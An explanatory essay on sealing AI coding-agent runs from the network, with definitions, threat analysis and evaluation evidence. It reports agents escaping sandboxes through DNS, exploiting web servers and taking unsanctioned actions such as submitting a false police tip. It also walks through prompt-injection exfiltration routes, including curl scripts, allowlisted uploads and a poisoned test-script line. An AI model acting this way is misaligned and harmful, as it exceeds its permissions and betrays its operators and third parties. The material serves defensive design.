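# Hermetic execution for AI coding agents: sealed runs with pre-fetched context

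## What a hermetic agent run is

In a hermetic agent run, an AI coding agent's result depends only on inputs that its operator listed beforehand, and the run affects the outside world only through the result that the operator releases. The operator collects the code, packages and documents the agent may use, cuts the agent off from the network while it works, and checks the finished change before applying it. The term comes from software engineering, where a hermetic build turns source code into a program using only inputs on a fixed list. The idea fits agents imperfectly, mostly because an agent's language model usually runs on somebody else's computers.

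### The agent, the harness and the sandbox

A large language model takes in text and continues it. It cannot open a file or run a test by itself. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes a loop that lets it do these things. The model writes the name of an action and its arguments in a prescribed format, an ordinary program carries out the action and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from the longer text. A coding agent is a language model that works in this loop to finish a programming task, reading and editing files and running commands. A run is everything from the first prompt to the final answer.

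The ordinary program, called the harness, sends the model its prompts, carries out the tool calls and returns the results. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation: "Claude Code is the harness, and Claude is the model inside it." The harness affects the result. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another on the 50 tasks of the SWE-Bench Mobile test. That is one success against six, too few to tell how large the gap is. But there is good reason to expect some gap, because according to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), a harness update can change which tools the model has, how much earlier text it sees and when the loop stops, even if the model stays the same. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) counted 1,911 releases of five harnesses up to August 2026, so it is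 hard to know what ran from a harness's name without its version number.

A sandbox encloses the programs that the agent starts. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, part of the manual for its coding agent Codex, describes it as the technical limit on what those programs can do, such as where they can write and whether they can reach the network. Operators often build one from a virtual machine or from a container, which gives a group of programs its own view of the file system and network.

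### What an agent fetches

An agent with open network access fetches what it needs while it works. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that even fixing a failing test may require the agent to install packages. Many projects keep a lockfile, which records the exact version, and usually the hash, of every package the project uses. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing even one byte of the file changes the hash, so a matching hash shows that the file is identical to the one originally recorded. The agent may also read library documentation, the issue in which a user reported the bug, or pages found through a web search.

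Evidence on how much agents fetch is patchy. In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) examined 557 real coding sessions and found 3,033 instances of an agent looking for, reading or writing documentation. Instruction files for agents and the agents' own working notes made up 60.5% of these, and API reference manuals 1.3%. Gao and Chen could observe only files in the repository, so their count misses whatever the agents read on the web and may make runs look easier to seal than they are.

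In *DoGBench*, Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark that asks agents to update the documentation of open-source projects after a code change. They audited an earlier version and found that in 31% of runs, the agent had retrieved the original pull request, the change as the project's maintainers had submitted it, even though the benchmark masked the project's identity.

Fetched text can also contain a prompt injection, which is text written to make the agent follow an attacker's instructions. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example in which a bug report contains a request to run a one-line script and report the output. The script posts the project's last commit message to the attacker's server. This is a small case of exfiltration, which means sending private data out of the environment without permission.

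### Hermetic builds

Google's engineers dealt with an easier version of this problem in ordinary compilation. According to Google's *Release Engineering*, two people who build the same revision of a product on different machines should get identical results. Google therefore made its builds insensitive to the software on the build machine, tied them to known versions of compilers and libraries, and barred them from relying on outside services. It later open-sourced its internal build tool, Blaze, as Bazel.

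Bazel's documentation lists two elements of hermeticity, isolation and source identity. Isolation means the build system downloads its own copies of compilers and other tools and keeps them in file trees it manages, so it does not use the host machine's versions. Source identity means it identifies inputs by hash, so any change to an input changes the hash.

Each element prevents a failure that the other does not. Tweag's *How to keep a Bazel project hermetic?* describes a client's problem on a shared build machine, where one build left a generated header file in a folder and a later build used it instead of the correct file of the same name. Hashing the declared files would not have helped, because nobody had declared the stray one. Conversely, a fully isolated build that takes its source from "the main branch" will compile different code once that branch changes.

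A compiler reads the files that a build recipe names, while an agent decides what to read and run as it works. SLSA's *Requirements*, an early draft of a security framework for software supply chains, called for a hermetic build to declare all its steps, sources and dependencies up front. An agent run can still declare its sources and dependencies, but not its steps. A comment in a source file, which a compiler ignores, may also redirect an agent.

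A build script that cannot download a file normally stops with an error, but an agent may find another way to get it. *Tracekit Box* describes a case that OpenAI reported in September 2026. During training, a sandboxed research agent reached a chatbot on the internet by hiding its traffic in DNS lookups, the queries that turn domain names into addresses. The sandbox's network filter did not cover DNS.

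Finally, an agent can produce different output from the same input, because the model draws each word fragment at random from a predicted distribution. Bazel's definition requires the same output for the same input, so taken literally it would exclude almost every agent.

### The definition in two halves

A workable definition asks for the same distribution of outputs and leaves the individual output free to vary. Let I stand for the declared inputs: the complete, versioned list of code, packages, documents, instructions and tools that the run may use, including the harness. Let M be the model version and its settings, W the state of the outside world, and Y the output, usually a set of edits to the code. M belongs on the declared list as well; it has its own letter because the operator often cannot store it with the rest. The inward half of the definition is then

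P(Y | I, M, W) = P(Y | I, M)

The equation means that once someone knows the declared inputs and the model, learning more about the outside world does not help them predict what the agent will produce. Suppose an operator runs a job on Monday, a package author publishes a new release on Tuesday, and the operator repeats the job on Wednesday. The two results may differ, but both are drawn from the same distribution, and the new release affects neither. The outside world can influence the output only through I, which contains packages and documents the operator copied from it.

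Gunsilius and colleagues model agents similarly for a statistical purpose, treating the agent as a fixed mapping from inputs to a result, with fresh randomness at every run. They also point out that some harnesses store notes that carry over from one run to the next. These notes are an input that is easy to forget, and keeping the mapping fixed requires holding them fixed too.

The outward half is that the run changes W only through the released Y. If the operator rejects the output, the world should be as it would have been had the agent never started, with no message sent and no copy of the code on another server. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) makes a similar formal assumption. In its design, a gatekeeper selects which of the agent's requests to carry out, and the agent cannot change the world in any other way, whether through files, network connections, shared memory or another channel.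 Both conditions depend on how the system is built, not on the agent behaving well, but the outward half is stricter about timing because a hermetic run releases only one thing, at the end.

Preventing an agent from affecting anything outside the sandbox does not make its result independent of the outside, or vice versa. If the sandbox contains a read-only view of a folder that colleagues keep editing, the agent cannot change anything outside, but its result depends on their edits. If the operator instead freezes every input but leaves open a send-only connection, the result depends on nothing outside, but the agent could still send the source code to a stranger's server.

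### Sandboxed, offline, allowlisted, deterministic, reproducible

Engineers use "hermetic" and related terms loosely. Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues note in *Deploying Code* that even Google's book on reliability engineering uses "hermetic" and "reproducible" interchangeably. The differences between these terms matter more for agents than they did for compilers.

"Sandboxed" means that a run has limits, but doesn't specify which ones. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that played puzzle-like games inside an isolated container. In an early version, the container had internet access and the agent's web search was on, so the run was sandboxed but far from hermetic. A sandbox may also restrict writing but not reading. The blog post *How to do hermetic builds* found that Bazel's sandbox made everything outside the working directory read-only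 but did not stop a build from reading it.

An offline agent runs its commands without a network connection. Codex works this way by default, but according to OpenAI, its web search tool still returns results from an index of web pages that the company maintains, unless the user disables the tool. The agent's result can therefore change when the index changes. Information can also reach an agent without a network. In a further 6% of runs in the *DoGBench* audit, the agent copied directly from other agents' earlier work because the agents shared a host machine.

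An allowlist names the network destinations a run may reach, and the sandbox blocks all others. It doesn't control what those destinations serve, so an agent that can reach only the public package registry will still pick up newer package versions unless something else pins them. This problem doesn't arise if the allowed address leads to a frozen store. P-SSCRM's *E.2.8 Hardened and isolated builds*, an entry in a supply-chain security framework, classifies a build environment as hermetic even though it connects to a hardened local repository of code and dependencies and to the servers that sign the finished code.

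A process is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. A script that downloads the newest version of a library and prints its version number contains no randomness, but its output depends on the day it runs. By contrast, a sealed agent's output varies even though nothing outside influences it.

According to Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies of the result. A build can be reproducible without being hermetic. In an example from Spradlin and colleagues, a build fetches the latest version of a dependency, so two builds match if they run at about the same time. A fully sealed build can also fail to be reproducible, for example if it loops over an unordered set and writes the entries in a different order each time. Determinism does not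 guarantee reproducibility either, because a run on a deterministic hosted model can't be reproduced once the provider retires the model.

### The model on someone else's server

The definition must separate the run from the outside world, and the model is usually outside. The provider hosts it in a data centre and the harness queries it over the internet, so even a "sealed" run usually has a network connection. The definition should therefore count the model both as a declared input, because its version and settings shape the output, and as a permitted channel, because the harness must exchange text with it.

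*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), for example, runs its agent in containers that can connect only to an allowlisted proxy for the model service. It also disables the agent's built-in web search, which could otherwise bring in outside information through that proxy.

This arrangement has two weak points. An operator can record a hosted model's version name but cannot hash the model itself, so the inward half holds only if the provider keeps serving the same model under that name. The outward half also has an exception, because any private code the harness sends to the model reaches the provider's machines.

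Both difficulties shrink when the operator runs an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on their own machine. The agents in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) worked in a container that had no route to the internet and could reach only the model server and a server that ran the inputs they submitted. Under either arrangement, whatever the model learned in training remains part of M. If the fix for a bug was public before training, the model may reproduce it from memory even in a sealed run.

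### Three phases

Spradlin and colleagues recommend declaring all of a build's inputs up front and letting only the orchestrator, a trusted program that sets up and starts the build, fetch them. A hermetic agent run separates set-up from the agent's work in the same way, using three phases. Products from OpenAI and Anthropic already make a similar separation.

In the preparation phase, the network is available and the agent has not started. The operator chooses exact versions and stores everything in an input bundle that identifies each file by its hash. For a bug fix, the bundle might hold the repository at a specific commit, the packages in the lockfile, a copy of the bug report, some pages of documentation and the harness. If a provider hosts the model, the bundle records the model's version and settings by name.

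In the sealed phase, the agent has no outside access except to the model. It reads and edits code and runs tests as usual. If it needs a package that is missing from the bundle, it has to work without it, and the run may fail for that reason alone.

The release phase starts once the agent has stopped. A program outside the sandbox collects the edits and runs the acceptance checks, which are automated tests of whether the result is acceptable. It then applies the edits to the real repository or discards them. No agent is running while the general network is open, so a hostile web page cannot misdirect one during that time. The agent has also stopped before its edits leave the sandbox, so it can no longer alter them.

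## What a sealed run guarantees and what it assumes

The three phases support four guarantees. While the agent works, no private data leaves the sealed environment, no new untrusted text or code enters it, and the agent changes nothing outside it. Afterwards, the operator has a complete record of what the run could have used. Each guarantee follows from a few assumptions about the machine and the network, which can be false without anyone noticing.

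### Confinement and noninterference

Computer scientists studied the outward half of the problem long before language models existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to confine a program while it runs so that it can't pass information to any program except its caller. A service program given a customer's private data, for example, might leak it to the service's owner. The program could write the data to a file that the owner reads later. Less obviously, it could encode the data in the bill it sends, or vary its load on the machine in a pattern that another program can measure. Lampson called the channel created by varying the load a covert channel, meaning one that wasn't designed for communication.

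The simplest way to confine a program is total isolation, where it calls no other program. Few useful programs can work that way. Lampson's looser rule is that anything the confined program calls must be either trusted or confined too. The operator of a sealed run can't confine a hosted model, so they have to trust it. An operator who runs the model locally can confine it instead.

Noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982, is a stricter and more general requirement. One group of users does not interfere with another if the second group would see exactly the same thing had the first group done nothing. This definition tests what observers see, so it doesn't depend on anyone having thought of every channel. For an agent run, let V stand for everything that outsiders other than the model provider can observe before release, and let a and b be any two input bundles.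 The outward half then requires

P(V | I = a) = P(V | I = b)

This means an outsider can't tell from watching whether the bundle held a real customer database or an empty file. Goguen and Meseguer dealt with deterministic machines. For a system that makes random draws, the natural extension is to compare probabilities. The earlier equation for the inward half applies the same idea in the other direction, requiring that the outside world not interfere with the output.

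Probably no real run passes this test. A large repository takes longer to work on than a small one, so anyone who can see when the run ends, or how much encrypted traffic goes to the model provider, learns a little about the bundle. An agent could in principle send information through the timing of its requests, but an attacker would have to observe the operator's network traffic to read it. Most operators can reasonably accept that risk. The guarantees below cover network connections and shared files, but not timing.

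### No exfiltration during the run

Before release, private data reaches only the model provider if three conditions hold. Every program in the run, including the harness's own tools, must be inside the seal. The seal's only opening must be the connection to the model. The provider must not share what it receives.

The first premise fails most easily, because a product's sandbox often covers only part of the product. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, a guide to running Claude Code under restrictions, explains that the sandbox encloses only the agent's shell commands. The agent's tools for reading and editing files work outside it, with the user's full privileges. Commands on an exclusion list, such as GitHub's command-line program, also run outside the sandbox and bypass the network filter. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*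 describes the same gap in many other products. Hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs when certain events occur, and local servers that give the agent extra tools often start outside the sandbox.

Restricting which commands the agent may run doesn't stop it from reaching the network. A harness can refuse any command that begins with `curl`, a program for making web requests, but Apache Magpie notes that the agent can make the same request from a line of Python. The guide treats such rules as a way to make unwanted requests harder, and relies on the network filter to block them.

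Agents can also break out of a sandbox that the operator has set up correctly. Containers share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host machine, so code inside a container can attack the kernel directly. NVIDIA recommends a full virtual machine for this reason. But misconfiguration seems to be the more common problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes running automated monitors over transcripts of the company's recent internal evaluations. Where Anthropic had used its own sandbox tooling, it found no model breaking the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

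If a route out of the sandbox does open, the agent can leak only what it can read. If the operator left passwords and access tokens out of the bundle, a thief may get source code but can't use it to log in anywhere. NVIDIA advises starting the sandbox with few or no credentials and adding only those the task needs. This protection is lost if the file-reading tool can also open credentials in the user's home folder.

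### No new untrusted text or code during the run

If the operator fixes every input by hash before the agent starts, and the connection to the model returns only what the model generates, then any hostile text or package the agent encounters was already in the bundle. The bundle can still contain malicious repositories, pull requests, git histories and agent instruction files, all of which NVIDIA names as carriers of prompt injection. Sealing the run doesn't remove these, so they have to be kept out during the preparation phase.

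The promise is still worth having, because attackers can still mislead agents with text. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, reports that a researcher asked Claude Code to summarise a web page and got it to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time. Even a far lower rate would be a problem for a company that runs thousands of agents. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, notes that vendors of filters for such text typically claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. An attacker can reword the same instruction endlessly and needs only one version to get through.

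Sealing also prevents the attacker from interacting with the agent during the run. With an open connection, an attacker can serve one page, see what the agent sends back, and write the next page in response. The attacker may even get the agent to open a remote shell, which lets them type commands on the machine. With a sealed run, the attacker has to write everything in advance, without seeing the private files or how the agent reacts.

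The assumption about the model connection is the weak one, because a provider's built-in web search can bring in outside text through it. If an operator forgets to turn the search off, the code and packages in the bundle still match their hashes, so the operator knows what the agent built and tested with, but no longer knows everything it read.

### No effects on outside systems

If the agent writes only to disposable copies and has no working connection through which to act on anything else, nothing outside the sandbox changes before release. The best evidence that this guarantee is worth the trouble is Anthropic's report of 9 October 2026, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It describes how Claude models acted on real websites, some of which belonged to federal, state and local government agencies in the United States. Claude exploited a basic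 software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases it found to be minimal.

*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the tip form. According to *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026), it wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, and left no name or contact details. Stan also relays a *New York Times* report that Anthropic's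 agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, which processed none of them. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal tests.

The Philadelphia case is useful evidence because the model reached the form during an ordinary task, with no attacker involved. A defence against prompt injection would not have stopped it. Withholding credentials would not have helped either, since the model could submit the tip anonymously. Removing the connection would have prevented it, but would also have made the task impossible, because the task called for live pages. A sealed version would have needed saved copies of them.

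Anthropic's report consists of examples, so it doesn't show how often such things happen. The one rate we have comes from a very different setting. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%). The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally restrict the model's hacking were off, so this rate is weak evidence about an agent that is fixing a bug. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in these tests.

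A run may have internet access even though its operator believes it is sealed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. A connection nobody has noticed may well be more dangerous than a known one, because an agent has less reason to hold back if it believes it is in a simulation, and operators have less reason to watch a run they think is sealed.

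If this premise fails, monitoring is almost the only safeguard left. Anthropic has deployed a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspect, to detect when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The operator of a coding agent could add a similar classifier, but it would help only when it detects the problem.

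### A complete record of what the run could have used

If the agent can reach only the bundle and the model, and the operator keeps the bundle, then the bundle's file list is a complete record of what the run could have used, apart from what the model learned in training. A log, by contrast, lists what the agent opened. If a widely used package turns out to be malicious, the operator can search the stored lists for its hash and find every run that could have used it, including runs where a script loaded the package but the log didn't record it.

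Anthropic's investigation of its four incidents shows how much work it can take to reconstruct this information afterwards. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. It found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Anthropic discovered those in August, while assembling material for the outside evaluator METR, and found the fourth incident among them. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, scanned them for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no further cases as severe.

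A list of each run's permitted connections is reliable only if the seal works. Such a list would not have spared Anthropic this, because it would have described the runs as offline, as the models' instructions did.

Even with a working seal, the record can be incomplete if the sandbox did not start empty. NVIDIA warns that long-running sandboxes accumulate downloaded packages, generated scripts and cached credentials. An agent may find and use an unlisted helper script from last week's job. The operator must then rely on the log, which may show that the agent ran the script but not where the script came from. Using a fresh sandbox for every run avoids this problem.

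### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", says an agent can be used to steal data when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta. It is dangerous because a model receives everything as one sequence of text and can't reliably tell its operator's instructions from instructions in a document. An attacker can therefore write a document that asks for the private data, and an agent that reads it may well send the data.

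Removing any one of the three stops the theft. A coding agent can hardly work without private data, which is usually the code it has to edit. It is also hard to shield from untrusted content, because outsiders write bug reports and packages. Outside communication is the easiest to give up, at least during the run, and sealing removes it. Vendors have tended to do the same when researchers reported attacks on their products. Willison lists more than a dozen vulnerable systems and notes that the vendors promptly fixed nearly all of them, usually by blocking the route data could take out of the system.

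The connection to the model still stays open during a sealed run, although an attacker would need access to the provider's records to collect anything from it. The trifecta also describes only data theft. The false police tip involved no private data, and the model needed only a way to reach the website.

### One injected issue, three runs

The injected bug report in OpenAI's example, mentioned earlier, includes a script for the reader to run. The script uses `git show HEAD` to print the latest commit and `curl` to post the result to an outside server. OpenAI says the script leaks the commit message, but `git show HEAD` normally prints the changed lines of code as well.

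In an open run, the agent downloads the report and runs the script to reproduce the bug, delivering the commit to the attacker. The request is hard to recognize as malicious because maintainers often run scripts from bug reports. A careful model may refuse, but the operator can't count on it. The attacker doesn't need a shell command either. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes an attack that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated on Google's Antigravity coding tool. A web guide with instructions in one-pixel type led the model to collect credentials and code, then send them out by browsing to a malicious site.

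Now suppose the operator turns on Codex's preset allowlist for common dependencies. The server in OpenAI's example isn't on it, so the script fails. But an attacker who expects an allowlist will choose a destination that is on it, such as GitHub, which accepts uploads. The bug report could include an access token for the attacker's own GitHub account and ask the agent to upload the "log" there. A filter that permits a site by name also permits writing to it, a type of gap that Apache Magpie warns about.

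Codex can also restrict the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which would block the upload. These requests can still carry data, because the agent can put the text of the commit in the URL. The attacker then needs a way to see which URLs an allowed site received. In *Codex agent internet access*, Willison counts 71 domains on the preset list and notes that any of them might let data leak out, though he still thinks restricting the methods is wise. An allowlist therefore blocks a careless version of the attack, but protection against a better one depends on domains that the operator does not control.

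In a sealed run, the operator has copied the bug report into the bundle, so the hostile text is inside the seal with the agent. The agent may well run the script, but `curl` can't reach a server and returns an error, and the commit goes nowhere except, perhaps, to the model provider. The bug report also includes the request to "provide the output". If the agent pastes the commit into its final answer and the operator's software posts that answer under a public bug report, the attacker can read it there. The release phase therefore has to check the output for leaks.

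The attacker can also ask for a malicious change rather than try to steal data during the run. Suppose the report says the fix should add the same line to the project's test script "to collect diagnostics", and a misled agent adds it. The line fails harmlessly in the sandbox, and the tests still pass if the script ignores the failure. But developers' machines are online, so once the operator merges the change, every developer who runs the tests sends the attacker their latest commit, even though the seal never failed. NVIDIA similarly warns that one poisoned hook in a repository can affect everyone who copies the repository.

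A subtler report might contain a request that doesn't involve the network, such as to accept expired passwords so that a login test passes.

### What no seal provides

Sealing a run does not make the agent's code correct. It may make the code worse, because an agent that can't look up how a library function works may guess. Fixing the inputs doesn't make them safe, either. A matching hash confirms only that a package is the one the operator chose, and that package could be malicious.

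Sealing a run also does not guarantee that its output is harmless, as the test script shows. NVIDIA excludes inaccurate or manipulated output from its sandboxing guidance and treats it as the user's responsibility. For a sealed run, that responsibility falls to whoever designs the acceptance checks and reviews the change.

Finally, sealing a run doesn't keep secrets from the provider of a hosted model. Apache Magpie notes that if the agent reads a project file containing a password, its reading tool will copy the password into the model's context (the text that the model works from), and none of the guide's protections can stop that. What happens to that text on the provider's servers depends on the provider's security and its contract with the operator. An operator who can't accept this has to keep the secret out of the bundle or run the model on their own hardware.

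## Which tasks can be sealed and what it costs

A task suits a sealed run if the operator can list its inputs before the agent starts, a machine can check the result, nothing in the task depends on a live system, and similar tasks come up often enough to justify the preparation. Version bumps and renames usually meet all four conditions, while production incidents meet almost none. Many everyday tasks, such as bug fixes and library migrations, meet only some, and the operator has to find out by trial whether a fixed list of inputs is enough.

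### The four conditions

An operator can list a task's inputs if someone who knows that type of task could write down what a competent programmer would need. The operator doesn't have to predict which files the agent will open, because the bundle can hold more than the agent uses. Benchmark builders already select tasks this way. Liu and colleagues, for example, excluded items from their documentation benchmark if they needed context beyond the public repository and the change or report that prompted the update. A company can't drop such work, but it can send it to an open run.

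The acceptance check has to be strong as well as automatic. In *GameLogicBench*, Che, Ge and colleagues (2026) asked agents to program game rules and tested the results in several scenarios the agents had not seen. On a subset of 36 tasks, 488 submissions failed the full evaluation, but 418 of them passed when rescored on only the one example scenario the agents could see. An operator with a check that weak would accept most of the bad work and couldn't tell whether a missing input had done any harm.

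A task's tests can depend on a live system. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared three harnesses with the network closed on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects. Eight tasks had to be dropped, all from the web-request library `requests`, because their tests call a public web service and hang offline. That is only 1.6%, but a benchmark contains only tasks whose tests somebody managed to run in a container. A company whose tests use a shared database or a payment provider's test server will probably have to drop more tasks, though it can sometimes replace the live system with recorded responses.

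A task counts as recurring if its type recurs. A team renames a particular function once, but it reuses the environment and checks it prepared for that rename when it renames another function.

The table applies the conditions to eight common tasks. The entries are judgements about typical cases, and a particular project may differ.

| Task | Inputs listable? | Machine check? | Free of live systems? | Recurs? | Suggested run |
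|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-level version bump | Yes: new package, lockfile, release notes | Existing tests | Usually | Weekly or more | Sealed |
| API rename across a repository | Yes: the repository and its tools | Compiler, tests, search for the old name | Yes | As a type | Sealed |
| Adding tests to an existing module | Yes | Tests must pass on correct code and fail on deliberately broken code | Usually | Often | Sealed |
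| Bug fix with a failing test | Mostly | The failing test and the rest of the suite | If the bug appears offline | Often | Sealed after a pilot |
| Migration to a new major version of a library | Mostly: migration guide, new package, its dependencies | Tests, which may miss changed behaviour | Usually | A few times a year | Sealed after a pilot, with a second run if needed |
| Documentation update after a code change | Mostly | Partial: links and examples | Yes | Often | Sealed, with human review |
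| Feature built on an unfamiliar service | No | Weak without the service's real responses | No | Rarely | Open research, then perhaps a sealed run |
| Production incident | No | Whether the service recovers | No | Never in the same form | Open, with a person in charge |

Tasks that involve an unfamiliar service are the most worth splitting into an open run and a sealed run. In the open run, an agent without access to private code can explore the service's documentation and save the useful pages. After a person reviews them, a second agent can write the feature in a sealed run, using recorded responses from the service. The final test still needs the real service.

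### Running a pilot

For the tasks marked "after a pilot", the operator can test the list before building the seal. They run the task type with the network on, in a disposable virtual machine that contains no passwords, access tokens or sensitive code, then log every request and check whether a fixed list would have covered them. Keeping secrets out of the machine would not have prevented the false police tip, so it is sensible to also refuse requests that send data and log them as attempts.

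The operator needs two logs, one from a proxy that all network traffic passes through and one of the harness's tool calls. The proxy can miss a search tool that runs on the model provider's servers, because the operator's network then carries only the usual traffic to the provider. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* reports a case in which disabling Codex's native web search left a second search tool available through a server for connected apps. Execution logs showed attempted calls to that tool in 15 of 8,424 runs, or 0.18%.

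The list also has to be fixed before the test. The operator could write it from the requests in a first batch of perhaps 20 tasks, then run 60 new tasks and compare their requests with the list. Testing the list on the batch that produced it would reveal no unlisted requests, however poor the list was. A web search should count as unlisted, since no one can predict what it will return.

Let p be the probability that a run makes at least one unlisted request. If runs are independent, the probability that n runs in a row make none is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

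p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 60, p is 0.049. If the true miss rate were above about 5%, a pilot of 60 runs would have less than a 5% chance of being clean. With no misses, the bound is roughly 3/n. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 clean runs. With one miss in 60 runs, the bound rises to 7.7%.

Repeated runs of the same task may not be independent. If the operator runs 12 tasks five times each, and the five runs of each task always request the same things, the pilot has 12 independent observations instead of 60, and the bound is 22%. The result also applies only to the model and harness that the operator tested.

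A clean pilot is good enough for planning inputs, where a rare miss causes one failed run, but it is weak evidence of security. At the 0.18% rate in the Codex case, about nine in ten pilots of 60 runs would have included no search calls. An attacker may need only one such call, so the operator still has to block the route.

A miss doesn't always mean that the sealed run would have failed, since agents fetch things they don't need. The operator can repeat the pilot tasks offline to see which ones fail, but 60 tasks are too few to measure a modest drop in the success rate. Liu and Han found that rerunning an unchanged setup reversed a median of 13% of outcomes on their 45 hardest tasks. By their calculation, a paired comparison needs about 450 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. Most teams can't run a pilot that size, so they have to rely on published comparisons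 to estimate the effect on success.

### Coding agents with and without web access

The published comparisons discussed here compare search with no search, or leave the answer accessible, so none isolates the effect of sealing. An ideal comparison would give the same agent the same tasks, once with a well-prepared bundle and once with open network access, with only the answer blocked.

*BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Its 500 tasks include fixing bugs that involve other repositories, fixing bugs that require scientific knowledge, migrating code to upgraded dependencies, and building whole repositories from a specification. Eight models attempted the tasks in OpenHands, an open-source harness, and again with the same workflow plus tools for searching the web and reading pages. A blocklist kept the agents away from the target repository's pages, where they could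 have found the solution.

Seven of the eight models scored higher with search, and the other lost 0.7 points. The average gain across all eight was 1.6 points and the biggest was 2.6, on scores mostly around 40 out of 100. Chen and colleagues also compared each model's scores on each task type. Of these 32 comparisons, 20 showed an improvement with search and 10 showed a decline. Search helped most with the scientific bugs, by an average of 3.4 points, and least with building repositories from a specification, by 0.6.

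These gains are small compared with ordinary variation. Liu and Han cite a study in which ten reruns of one unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to six points, so the gain for any single model could be luck. Chance is a less likely explanation for gains in seven of the eight models. If search made no difference and the models were independent, at least seven would improve about 3.5% of the time. I still wouldn't treat the 1.6 points as the performance lost by sealing, because the two arms differ in their tools, not in whether they have a network connection. The blocklist also covered shell commands, which suggests that the agents' shells could reach the internet. If that was also true without the search tools, the comparison understates how much network access helps. It may also overstate the loss from sealing, because a sealed agent could have the relevant documentation in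 its bundle.

Chen and colleagues report a much larger gain for Codex with GPT-5.4, from 48.48 to 56.65, but here they changed only the prompt. The new prompt encouraged the agent to search, which then made about 2.8 times as many web-search calls. So search may add more than 1.6 points for an agent that uses it well, though the new prompt could have helped in other ways. Searching can also mislead an agent. In one case, an agent looked up material for a newer version of Django, a web framework, and wrote code that didn't work with the repository's older tests. Storing documentation for the installed version in the bundle would have made that mistake less likely.

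Bigger gains from an open network often come from copying the answer. In early runs with web access, Liu and Han found that DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the project's own fix in 312 of 439 attempts. The attempts that fetched it passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for those that never used the network. The comparison was not randomised, and fixes may have been easier to find for some kinds of task than others. Claude models fetched the fix in only 4 of 445 attempts, which is a good reason to repeat a pilot after changing models. Che and colleagues tested five combinations of model and harness on tasks in existing game projects, in both sealed and open runs. The four that retrieved the original source code all solved more tasks with the network open.

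*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) reports that no benchmark it surveyed blocked the network itself, which means many published scores may include copied fixes. A company fixing its own private code can't expect the same help, because nobody has published the fix. But if the bug is in an open-source dependency, a good programmer would fetch the upstream fix, and the operator can add it to the bundle.

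Two studies of tasks other than everyday bug fixing found that web access had little or no effect on final results. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) set agents 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Web search had no measurable average effect on scores. Agents used 180 retrieved ideas in their submissions, but 132 of these also appeared in offline runs, so the models could often come up with them without searching. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) gave Qwen3.8-Max 82 open problems in theoretical science. The model solved five with or without the web, but web access raised the number on which it made substantial partial progress from 59 to 68.

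Many coding agents rarely use the web even when they can. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), web access made up less than 1% of tool calls. There is also some evidence that agents don't usually fail for lack of information. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested different ways of supplying repository guidance on 17 real tasks and found no measurable change in correctness, though its data could rule out only effects larger than 10 to 15 points. The agents failed mainly because they couldn't implement the solution.

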